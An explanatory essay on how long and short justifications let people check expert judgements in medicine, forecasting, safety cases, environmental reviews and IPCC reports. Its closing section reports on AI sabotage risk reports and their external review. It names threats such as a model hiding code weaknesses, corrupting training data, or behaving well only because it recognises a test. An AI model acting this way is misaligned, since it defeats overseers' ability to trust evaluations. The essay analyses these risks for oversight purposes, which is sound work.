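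Those 12 words don't explain why the signs should be enough. For that, the doctor relies on studies such as *Decision rules for the use of radiography in acute ankle injuries* (1993), in which emergency physicians applied the refined rules to 453 patients. X-rays showed ankle fractures in 50 of them, and the rules had identified all 50. Following the rules would have avoided about a third of the ankle X-rays. With only 50 fractures, though, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 93 per cent.

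Studies at other hospitals got different results. *Sensitivity of the Ottawa rules*, a 1995 study at a community hospital, found that the rules missed five of 93 ankle fractures, detecting 94.6 per cent. Gomes, Chau and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures*, pooled 15 studies of adults and found that the rules detected 91 per cent of fractures, with individual studies ranging from 59 to 100 per cent. An earlier review that they cite put the figure for adults at 99.4 per cent.

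This disagreement matters a good deal to the woman with the twisted ankle. Suppose 110 of every 1,000 patients have a fracture, about the same rate as among the 453. On the figures of Gomes and colleagues, the rules would clear roughly 232 patients, and 10 of them, about 4 per cent, would have a fracture. On the earlier review's figures, the rules would clear about 288 patients, and fewer than one, about 0.2 per cent, would have a fracture. The doctor would write the same 12-word note either way. To judge how reliable the note is, a checker would have to read the studies and decide which ones had patients and doctors most like those in the case she is checking.

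She would also have to trust the examination. In 1993 the researchers compared how physicians interpreted the original rules in 116 patients. The physicians' agreement for the ankle was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. So a second doctor who presses on the same ankle may reach a different answer, even though the rules are simple.

A short rule can still be better than a long deliberation. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with fixed formulas or procedures. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in the other 65. One reason is that a formula treats the same evidence the same way every time, while people don't.

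### Long arguments for hard cases

Doctors sometimes write out a diagnostic argument in full. The *New England Journal of Medicine* has published case discussions from Massachusetts General Hospital for about a century. Each presents a patient's history and test results. A specialist, who usually hasn't been told the diagnosis, then goes through the possible diseases and explains why each does or doesn't fit. At the end, a colleague reports the result of the decisive test. Each discussion takes several pages.

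Editors choose these cases for being difficult and instructive, so they are even less typical of medicine than the classification of finite simple groups is of mathematics. But they show what a diagnosis looks like when someone spells out the steps. Much of the argument works by elimination, so it can fail if the specialist's initial list of diseases leaves out the right one. A reader can check each reason for ruling out a disease without noticing the omission. Another specialist would be more likely to notice it, which is one reason hospitals discuss such cases in front of an audience of doctors.

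### Diagnoses that come before their reasons

According to *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, doctors think of a few possible diagnoses within seconds of meeting a patient, and these determine what they ask and how they interpret the answers. Melo, Scarpin and colleagues (2011), in *How Doctors Generate Diagnostic Hypotheses*, suggest that thinking of a diagnosis is much like naming a familiar object. They tested the idea by scanning the brains of 25 radiologists as they diagnosed chest X-rays and named ordinary things.

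Doctors' first guesses are often right, but they are not reliable enough to replace further investigation. In *Predictive ability of an early diagnostic guess*, primary care doctors saw patients with chest pain and guessed the cause after the first minutes of the visit. Of these guesses, 51 per cent matched the diagnosis that stood a year later. Among severely ill patients, 65 per cent did. After the doctors finished their investigations, more than 80 per cent of their diagnoses were correct.

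The doctor's first guess also affects what goes in the record. *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* describes an experiment in which general practitioners thought aloud about a case. Those who didn't mention cancer after reading a short description of the patient were less likely to diagnose it at the end. In two other studies, doctors who received a list of possible diagnoses at the start were more accurate than those who didn't. This makes it hard to check a diagnosis from the notes alone. If the doctor never thought of cancer, she probably didn't ask the questions that would have pointed to it, and the notes will look consistent with whatever she did think of.

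### Images seen for under a second

Radiologists can sometimes tell that an image is abnormal before they have had time to search it. In a 1975 experiment, Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed chest X-rays for a fifth of a second. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* reports that experienced radiologists noticed more than 70 per cent of the abnormalities.

Later experiments used mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The radiologists saw each image for between a quarter of a second and two seconds and rated how abnormal it seemed. After a quarter of a second, they would have rated an image with cancer above a normal one about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. People with no medical training did no better than chance at that speed. The experimenters also asked 15 of the radiologists to click where they thought the abnormality was. The radiologists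 were right about 15 per cent of the time, the same as if they had clicked at random.

The radiologists therefore had some real information but couldn't point to the lesion, which is the simplest reason to give for a reading. Sometimes there is no lesion to point to. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 23 radiologists older mammograms from women who later developed breast cancer. Some had no visible sign of cancer, yet the radiologists could still detect something abnormal. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* found that the impression was not much stronger when radiologists could look for as long as they liked.

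An impression like this is weak evidence about any one woman. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues, 2023), 39 readers rated the same 160 mammograms twice, at least a month apart, after seeing each for half a second. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the median reader's two sets of ratings agreed at 0.48. Agreement between readers, on a slightly different scale, was 0.31. The images were harder than usual, because the ones with cancer were all cases that one of two radiologists had originally missed. Even so, Gandomkar and colleagues advise radiologists to keep searching when an image looks normal at first.

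### When to trust a judgement without reasons

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein studied how firefighters and nurses use it successfully. They expected to disagree, but agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. First, the situation must contain reliable cues to what is going on or what will happen next. Second, the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. The expert's confidence is a poor guide, because intuitions that come from skill feel the same as those that don't.

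Medicine meets these conditions for some tasks but not others, and Kahneman and Klein put doctors among the professions that are skilled at some of their tasks and poor at others. An anaesthetist finds out within minutes if she has misjudged a dose. A radiologist who misses a cancer may not find out for two years, if ever, since a colleague may read the next mammogram. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, which gave them the disease.

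Reasons an expert finds after deciding can still be worth checking, as in mathematics and law. Kahneman and Klein mention that Garry Kasparov played some moves that other grandmasters could not have found but could see were good once someone took them through the position.

They also describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. Researchers questioned them about particular babies and made a list of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the list, and it became the basis of a training course.

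The list may not be exactly what the nurses were responding to. That would matter to a psychologist, but a doctor only needs to know whether babies with these signs turn out to be infected, which blood tests can show. The reconstructed reasons are useful because someone can test them. When a doctor explains a hunch about one patient with an untested reason, a reader can check that the patient had the symptom but not that the symptom means what the doctor says.

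### How doctors check each other

Doctors often check a diagnosis by making it again. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a hospital where two radiologists independently read every screening mammogram. One of them missed a subtle distortion, and the other recommended further tests, which found an invasive cancer. The second radiologist didn't need the first one's reasons. This check works even when the expert can't explain what she saw, but it takes nearly as much work as the original reading and requires a second expert.

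How often a second opinion differs from the first depends mostly on which cases get one. When patients came to Johns Hopkins Hospital for treatment in the 1990s, its pathologists routinely re-examined the tissue samples behind their diagnoses. They made a major change to the diagnosis in 86 of 6,171 cases, or 1.4 per cent. A 2017 study at the Mayo Clinic followed 286 patients whose doctors had referred them to its general internists. The final diagnosis was clearly different from the original in 21 per cent of cases, more precise in 66 per cent and the same in 12 per cent. Doctors tend to refer the patients they are unsure about, so the 21 per cent is weak evidence about diagnoses in general.

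The difficulty of the case matters too. In a 2015 study by Joann Elmore and colleagues, 115 pathologists each diagnosed a set of breast biopsies from a single slide per case. They agreed with a panel of three experts 75 per cent of the time. Agreement was 96 per cent for invasive cancer but 48 per cent for atypia, in which some cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. The pathologists had the same evidence, so reading a colleague's reasons may do little to resolve disagreements about atypia.

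Autopsies come closer to showing who was right. Kaveh Shojania and colleagues reviewed 53 sets of autopsies in 2003. In the median set, 23.5 per cent of autopsies revealed that doctors had missed the main disease or the cause of death, and in 9 per cent the mistake might have changed the outcome. Hospitals autopsy only a small share of patients who die, and probably choose puzzling cases more often. Allowing for this, the team estimated that a modern American hospital would find major errors in about 8 per cent of deaths if it autopsied them all, and in about 24 per cent of its autopsies if it examined only one death in 20.

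For patients who live, the usual way to check a diagnosis is to wait and see what happens. The chest pain study compared early guesses with the diagnosis a year later. Over many patients, follow-up gives a doctor something like a forecaster's track record. But it misses many wrong diagnoses, because many illnesses go away whatever the doctor called them, and a treatment can work even if the diagnosis was wrong.

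### Checking a diagnosis made by AI

Diagnostic programs can also give reasons. In a 2023 experiment, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether these reasons help clinicians catch a program's mistakes. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without help, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Predictions from an ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced its prediction.

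The researchers then used deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. The highlighting could have revealed the bias, because it marked parts of the image unrelated to the disease. But accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the highlighting, and the difference between the two drops was small enough to be chance. Looking at a highlighted X-ray takes a few seconds, so the length of the explanation can't have stopped the clinicians from checking it.

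## Forecasters' written reasons

Researchers can compare forecasters' reasons with their accuracy, because forecasters usually learn whether an event happened. Nobody can make that comparison for most court opinions, and a doctor may never learn whether a diagnosis was right. One of the largest collections of forecasters' reasons comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of people estimated the probabilities of political and economic events, such as whether talks with North Korea would resume by a certain date. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, encouraged its forecasters to give an explanation, called a *rationale*, for each estimate.

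### How much forecasters write

Most rationales are very short. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started with 424,764 rationales from the project. Around 175,000 were stock phrases, such as "Affirming prior forecast". The study kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words, which left 55,463. Their median length was 35 words, which takes about nine seconds to read, and the mean was 60.

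*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) gives the average length of written reasons for different groups of forecasters. The table covers the tournament's last year and shows accuracy in standard deviations above the average forecaster. *Superforecasters* are people with the best results in earlier years, whom the project put on teams with each other.

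| Group | Mean words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 28 | −0.07 |
| Individuals, trained | 46 | 0.01 |
| Individuals, trained and graded on their reasoning | 62 | 0.00 |
| Teams, trained | 54 | 0.21 |
| Teams, trained and graded on their reasoning | 73 | 0.18 |
| Superforecaster teams | 83 | 0.39 |

Better forecasters wrote more. Forecasters who expected a grade for their reasoning wrote 16 to 20 more words, but this didn't make them more accurate.

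Tournaments also give people little time to write. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* points out that spending ten hours on each question is hard in a tournament with 30 or more, which would take at least 300 hours. Organisers need that many questions to tell skill from luck.

A rationale of a few dozen words leaves out nearly all the evidence. In one 2019 tournament, forecasters estimated the probability that North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile between 20 June and 30 September. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017. A reader can look up the date of the last launch, but neither rationale explains how its stated fact leads to a probability.

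### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

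Forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. If an event has an 80 per cent chance, saying so gives an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Claiming certainty gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, which is worse.

But the person who claims certainty gets the better score on four questions out of five. The honest forecaster pulls ahead only over many questions, with about a 98 per cent chance of leading after 65 independent questions like this one. A single outcome is weak evidence about who reasoned better. North Korea tested a medium-range missile on 2 October 2019, two days after the question closed, so a forecaster who had thought a launch likely was nearly right but still got a bad score.

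### Judging a forecast by its rationale

Forecasters' writing gives some indication of their skill. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, analysed 55,099 forecasts by 2,284 people on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The best 500 forecasters averaged 69 tokens (words and punctuation marks) per rationale, and the worst 500 averaged 47. Programs given only the text identified which of these two groups a person belonged to about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

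One rationale was about as useful as one scored forecast for identifying good forecasters. When the programs ranked people by their first rationale alone, 35 of the top 50 were in the better half of forecasters. When people were ranked by the Brier score of their first forecast, the number was 32, and that score could be calculated only once the outcome was known.

The best forecasters on the site expressed more uncertainty, cited outside sources more often, and wrote more about the past and less about the future. But these traits don't always indicate that a particular forecast is accurate. Zong and colleagues also studied financial analysts' predictions of company earnings, and found that forecasts more accurate than the analyst's usual contained fewer uncertain statements. A plausible explanation is that good forecasters admit doubt when they have it, so they are more often right when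 they express none.

Karvetski and colleagues (2022) focused on two habits. The first was using a comparison class, as the forecaster who mentioned the 2017 launch did. The second was weighing opposing considerations, which a program detected from words such as "however". The first habit had a correlation of 0.32 with forecasters' accuracy and the second 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In a later tournament with 485 paid forecasters, the correlations were 0.18 and 0.20.

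Forecasters were poor at reporting their own methods. In the Good Judgment Project's last year, they ticked a box if they had considered a comparison class. Ticking the box correlated with accuracy at only 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the program's analysis of what they wrote.

In their 2026 study, Karvetski and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, score each rationale for 60 features, such as overconfidence, reliance on gut feeling and use of statistics. They combined the scores into one number, which had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast and 0.51 with a person's average accuracy over a season.

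Human readers did much worse than the program on the same kind of material. During the last season, other forecasters rated rationales for usefulness on a five-point scale. They had already answered the same questions, so they knew the subject, but they didn't see the probability that went with each rationale. For the 5,190 rationales with enough ratings, the average rating had a correlation of 0.07 with the forecast's accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the program's score.

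The raters liked long rationales. The square root of the word count correlated at 0.62 with their ratings but hardly at all with accuracy. The raters also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of a poor forecast.

Readers did better in a later experiment with 42,809 rationales, where forecasters rated how much each one helped them update their own forecasts. Those ratings correlated 0.19 with accuracy, slightly better than the program's 0.16. The readers again preferred longer rationales.

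The rationales in the first comparison averaged 133 words, so their length can't have stopped people from judging them. Part of the trouble is luck, which keeps any correlation with a single outcome low. The stated reasons also don't determine the probability, so two people can agree with every sentence of a rationale while one puts the chance at 20 per cent and the other at 40.

Both the program and the readers were better at spotting bad forecasts than at picking out the best ones. Forecast accuracy rose steeply with the program's score across the lowest-scoring third of rationales, and only slightly after that. A rationale might therefore be much more useful for rejecting a forecast than for accepting one.

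### Track records and averages

Karvetski and colleagues (2026) also compared the written reasons with other ways of predicting accuracy. These are average correlations over three pairs of consecutive seasons:

| Indicator | One forecast | A whole season |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Program's score for the rationales | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Word count | 0.03 | 0.30 |

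The track record was clearly the best guide to whom to trust over a season. The season measure also gives more weight to people who answered more questions, which probably raises the 0.70 somewhat, since active forecasters tend to stay active. But a track record takes weeks or months to build, while a rationale is available from the start.

Averaging many forecasts improves accuracy further, and nobody has to assess an argument to do it. Suppose three people give an event a 60, 70 and 95 per cent chance, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.0025, an average of 0.084. The mean of their forecasts, 75 per cent, scores 0.0625, which is better by about 0.022. The improvement is the same if the event doesn't happen.

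This always works, because the improvement equals the variance of the forecasts. But it only guarantees that the mean forecast does at least as well as the typical member of the group. Here, the person who said 95 per cent beat the average. Averaging also can't remove a mistake that everyone shares.

In the Good Judgment data, average forecasts from people with good records, or from people whose rationales usually scored well, were more accurate than the average of everyone's forecasts. Selecting individual forecasts by their rationales helped little, especially when the researchers used the median, which already limits the influence of extreme forecasts.

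Rationales may still help the forecasters themselves. Members of Good Judgment's teams had to justify their forecasts to each other, and working in a team raised accuracy by about 0.18 standard deviations. So teammates may have checked some of the reasoning, even if the person who uses the final forecast never sees it.

### Where track records run out

Forecasting is probably the clearest case in which a track record can replace an argument. Outsiders can eventually see the answer, which meets Goldman's condition, and forecasters get quick, clear feedback, similar to what Kahneman and Klein require before they trust an expert's intuition. A track record can't replace an argument when the answers come too late or too rarely.

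Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, analysed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but not changes to borders. The 25-year forecasts made in 1997 couldn't be scored until 2022. An organisation that needs a 25-year forecast today can't wait that long to find out who is good at making them, and a forecaster's record on questions that close within months may not show how accurate they are over decades.

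Forecasts of rare events have a similar problem, even when the outcomes are known quickly. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 per cent chance of happening this year, and another gives each 0.1 per cent. If the first is right, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them happens. A year without any of these disasters would therefore not settle which forecaster is right, although their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

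For a one-off event, there may be no relevant track record. A forecaster who has done well on elections and interest rates has shown some general skill, but it is hard to know how much that skill helps with a question unlike any she has answered before. This is one reason forecasters with excellent records can keep disagreeing about the risks of advanced AI. Forecasters' reasons matter more in such cases, even though readers aren't very good at judging them.

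### Intelligence estimates

Intelligence agencies make many forecasts of this kind and usually write much longer justifications. The October 2002 US National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons was about 90 pages long, with a five-page summary. Congressional aides later told the *Washington Post* that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond the summary before Congress voted on the war.

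A person could have read the 90-page document in an afternoon and found some useful warnings, such as the Energy Department's doubt that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. But the claims about biological weapons relied heavily on an informant known as Curveball, whose story was false, and no senator could have discovered that from the document.

Published estimates leave out even more. In their January 2017 report on Russian interference in the US election, the intelligence agencies said that its conclusions matched those of the classified version but that it omitted the full supporting evidence. The public could follow the reasoning but had to trust the agencies about the facts.

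Estimates also tend to use words instead of numbers. The directive that American analysts follow defines "likely" as a chance of 55 to 80 per cent. If a "likely" event doesn't happen, the forecast's Brier score is 0.30 if the word meant 55 per cent and 0.64 if it meant 80 per cent.

*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* examined 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and translated the 2,013 that used such terms into numbers. These forecasts were well calibrated, meaning events happened about as often as the analysts' words implied. The analysts were, if anything, too cautious, and their accuracy didn't seem to come mainly from easy questions. This is good evidence for trusting the organisation in general, but it doesn't help a reader recognise another mistake like the one about Iraq.

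IARPA later shifted its focus from accuracy to the quality of written arguments. Its CREATE programme, which ran in the late 2010s, paid four university-led teams to build software to help groups of analysts reason better and explain themselves more clearly. One team, at Monash University in Australia, had small groups draw diagrams showing how each piece of evidence should change the probability of a conclusion. Members first worked separately, then compared and revised their answers.

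In a controlled experiment, the Monash groups wrote better answers to made-up intelligence problems than individuals who worked alone with ordinary tools. Graders marked the answers against a prepared scheme. The groups had both the software and each other, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped. It also measured how well people argued about invented cases rather than how accurately they forecast, and the Good Judgment ratings suggest that a rationale can impress readers even when the forecast is inaccurate.

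### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people on questions that close within a few months. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the two in a continuing test called ForecastBench. An earlier update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported that superforecasters led the best AI models by 0.017 Brier points, and the institute expected the gap to close around November 2026. But its July 2026 update, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reports that several AI systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

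Good Judgment, the company that employs the superforecasters, disputes this in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers. The institute itself says its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. Good Judgment sells forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its criticism is fair.

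Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters can see the current price. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters' median, had clearly beaten the price, after allowing for the number of comparisons. A tie between people and AI on these questions may therefore only mean that neither improves much on the market price.

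Tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus avoid both problems better. Ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots during the same months, and the bots can't see their answers. On the site's scale, 0 means the two sides did equally well and a negative number means the professionals won. A team of the ten best bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 Metaculus reported a score of −1.25 over 99 questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives −0.26 for the summer, which is far too small to distinguish from zero.

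The best individual professionals still have a small edge. In the summer four of the ten beat every individual bot, though nine had done so in the spring. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes changing his mind about AI forecasters within a year. In August AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest, where they competed directly with people. (He works with a company that builds one of them.)

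Combining forecasts helps bots much as it helps people. The best single bot in the spring scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots lowered the score, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

It is less clear that an AI system's rationale helps a reader decide whether to trust its forecast. *LLM-as-a-Prophet (2025)* compared the reasoning of several models, using an AI judge and human raters with the same instructions. GPT-5 beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.95 points on how well it put its evidence together, but by only 0.12 on its choice of sources. GPT-5 also made better forecasts. But a reader usually has to tell one model's good forecasts from its bad ones, and these scores only compare different models.

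The style of a rationale may be an even poorer guide to forecasting skill with AI than with people. Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots with the same instructions, which were to describe the current situation, one way the event could happen and one way it could fail to happen, and to remember that the world usually changes slowly. A person who writes this way has probably learned good habits, but all of these bots would do it because they were told to. Yet the best bot averaged 11.3 points per question against the others, while the twelfth best averaged 5.9.

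A rationale can at least show where a forecast came from. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system predicted US interest rate decisions about as accurately as the market did. In its rationale for the April 2026 meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A reader who knows this can look up the market price instead of using the forecast.

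## Safety cases and scientific assessments

A regulator deciding whether to license a new kind of reactor can't wait for it to build up a track record, because the first failure could be a disaster. No single expert can settle the question either, since it involves the physics of the fuel, the strength of the welds and the behaviour of the operators. The company that wants the licence therefore has to write a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

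### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose an aircraft has a compartment with fuel pipes and a duct that carries very hot air. The claim is that a fire will start there on at most one flight in a million. The argument is that a fire needs both a fuel leak and a gap in the duct's insulation. Each happens on one flight in 1,000, so both happen on one in a million. The evidence is maintenance records of how often mechanics found leaks and gaps.

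A checker can examine each part of the argument separately, and might find that the records are incomplete. The argument also assumes that leaks and gaps are independent, but old aircraft may tend to have both. If half of the flights with a leak also had a gap, a fire could start on one flight in 2,000, which is 500 times the stated rate. It's harder to notice if the engineer missed another way for fuel to reach the duct. A specialist who diagnoses by elimination can make the same mistake by leaving a disease off the list.

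Real safety cases are much larger. At the end of 2016, NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, sent the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission an application of more than 12,000 pages. By its own count, it also gave the regulator's auditors access to over 2 million pages of supporting material. At three minutes a page, one person could read the application in about 600 hours, but the supporting material would take about 50 working years, so auditors have to choose what to read. The Commission's staff finished their technical review in August 2020, about three and a half years after accepting the application, and left three design questions for later applicants to settle. British regulators took about five years to assess the EPR, the reactor design now being built at Hinkley Point. Much of that time went on questions to the designers and changes to the design, so it doesn't measure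 hours of checking.

### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had written a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, at a cost of more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave (2009) concluded in *The Nimrod Review* that the safety case "missed the key dangers". Leaking fuel could reach a hot-air duct, and a system added for in-flight refuelling made this more likely. Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have identified these risks and prevented the crash.

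The safety case mentioned the compartment where the fire probably started, but rated a fire there as improbable. BAE's reports left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". QinetiQ approved the work without reading the reports. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they relied on its track record while appearing to check the argument.

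Haddon-Cave also complained that military safety cases were too long, and that some of the bulk was there to justify invoices and give the document a "thud factor". Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists the six principles *The Nimrod Review* proposed for better safety cases, which include making them succinct, easy to understand and "document-lite". The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

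### Environmental impact statements

Many safety cases are confidential, so nobody has good statistics on their length. US environmental impact statements, however, are public. A federal agency has to write one before it approves a project likely to significantly affect the environment, such as a large mine or a motorway.

*Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020), by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees environmental reviews, covers 656 final statements. Their median length was 447 pages and their mean was 661, excluding appendices. The appendices averaged another 1,042 pages, with a median of 423. The Council recommended at most 150 pages of main text, or 300 for unusually complex projects, but about half of the 2018 statements had more than 300.

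Some of this length has little to do with how hard the question is. Final statements averaged 86 pages more than the drafts, mostly because agencies added public comments and their own replies. Eighteen statements grew by more than 1,000 pages. The Council on Environmental Quality also suggests that agencies write more when they expect a lawsuit or when one statement must serve several agencies, though it didn't measure either effect.

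Environmental impact statements also take years to write. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a median of 2.2 years for those issued in 2024, down from 3.6 years in 2019. Of the 1,903 statements it covers, 15 took between 13 and 14 years. These times include pauses when nobody was working on a statement.

In 2023 Congress made the page limits binding. The U.S. Code now allows 150 pages, or 300 for a project of "extraordinary complexity", not counting citations or appendices. Zapatka and Landau (2026), in *NEPA by the Numbers*, found that the median length of statements for energy projects fell from 260 pages to 212 after the change, and that 35 per cent still exceeded 300. They counted 500 words as a page and left out maps and tables, so their page counts aren't comparable with the Council's. A statement of 212 such pages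 has 106,000 words and takes over seven hours to read. Agencies may have moved material into the appendices, which the study didn't examine.

Most decisions don't need a document like this. Zapatka and Landau found that 91 per cent of federal reviews of energy projects and related actions used an exemption for types of action that normally do little harm. Those reviews take days or weeks. As with Supreme Court opinions, long documents come from a small, unusual share of decisions.

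Opponents of a project can challenge the statement in court, which gives someone a reason to read it closely. But judges rarely decide whether its predictions are right. In 2021 a federal board approved an 88-mile railway in Utah, mainly to carry crude oil, after preparing a 600-page statement with another 3,000 pages of analysis, according to the law firm Holland & Hart. An appeals court found the statement inadequate because it hadn't properly considered the effects of more drilling and refining elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, ruling that courts must show agencies "substantial judicial deference" in these cases, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025).

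Few people check later whether the predictions in environmental impact statements came true. In the 1980s, Paul Culhane checked 239 predictions from 29 statements. Most gave no number, which made them hard to prove wrong.

### The IPCC's three layers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, assesses published research on the climate for governments. Its sixth assessment had three main reports:

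| Report | Pages | Works cited | Review comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science (2021) | 2,391 | over 14,000 | 78,007 |
| Impacts and adaptation (2022) | 3,056 | over 34,000 | 62,418 |
| Reducing emissions (2022) | about 2,000 | over 18,000 | 59,212 |

The physical science report has a 30-page summary for policymakers. Someone checking the whole report would need about seven working years just to read the works it cites, assuming an hour for each.

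Someone who doubts a single sentence has much less to read. The summary estimates that people warmed the planet by 1.07°C between the late 19th century and the 2010s. It cites a section of Chapter 3, which bases the estimate mainly on three studies. A climate scientist could read the section and the studies in a few days, though the studies depend on temperature records and climate models that took decades to build.

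The summary, the chapter and the cited study are layers of one justification, and different people check each layer. Journal referees review most of the studies before publication, and the chapter authors don't repeat them. Experts and governments comment on the draft chapters, the authors have to respond to every comment, and separate review editors check that they do. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line without rechecking the chapters, while the chapter authors make sure it stays consistent with them. Approving the summary of the physical science report took 12 days, or two and a half pages a day.

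A mistake can get through if the people responsible for one layer fail. The IPCC's 2007 report on impacts stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, which was far too soon. The chapter cited a report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken the date from a magazine article. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors left the date in. The claim did not appear in the summary for policymakers, and specialists exposed the error about two years later.

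A Dutch government agency then checked the report's regional chapters. It found more mistakes, but none that undermined the main conclusions. The agency had caused one of them itself by giving the IPCC the wrong figure for how much of the Netherlands lies below sea level.

### Risk reports from AI developers

AI developers have begun to write similar documents about their own models. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its Claude Opus 4 model was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through *sabotage*, meaning harmful actions that the model takes on its own. Anthropic finished the main draft for review on 20 August 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed the report and published its verdict about ten weeks later, on 28 October.

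METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. METR saw the unredacted report, interviewed employees and asked whether any whistleblower had raised concerns. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems. Anthropic revised its report in response, and the final review listed 9 minor and 3 significant problems.

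The next review was faster. Anthropic sent METR a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, and METR returned a draft review two weeks later. The report considers eight ways the model could do serious harm, such as hiding weaknesses in code or corrupting the data used to train later models. It also makes four general claims:

- Anthropic's training is unlikely to give a model dangerous goals.
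- Tests found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6.
- The model very probably couldn't have hidden them from the tests.
- It isn't good enough at secret reasoning and long-term plans to do great harm under Anthropic's safeguards.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives a separate verdict on 15 claims. METR found significant problems with the reasoning behind eight of them, but it still agreed with nine claims, mostly agreed with five and was uncertain about one, the claim that the model couldn't have hidden dangerous goals. METR mainly worried that the model could recognise an artificial test and behave well because of it. Anthropic relied on the same tests to rule out several kinds of sabotage, so this doubt weakened its argument for three of those eight claims.

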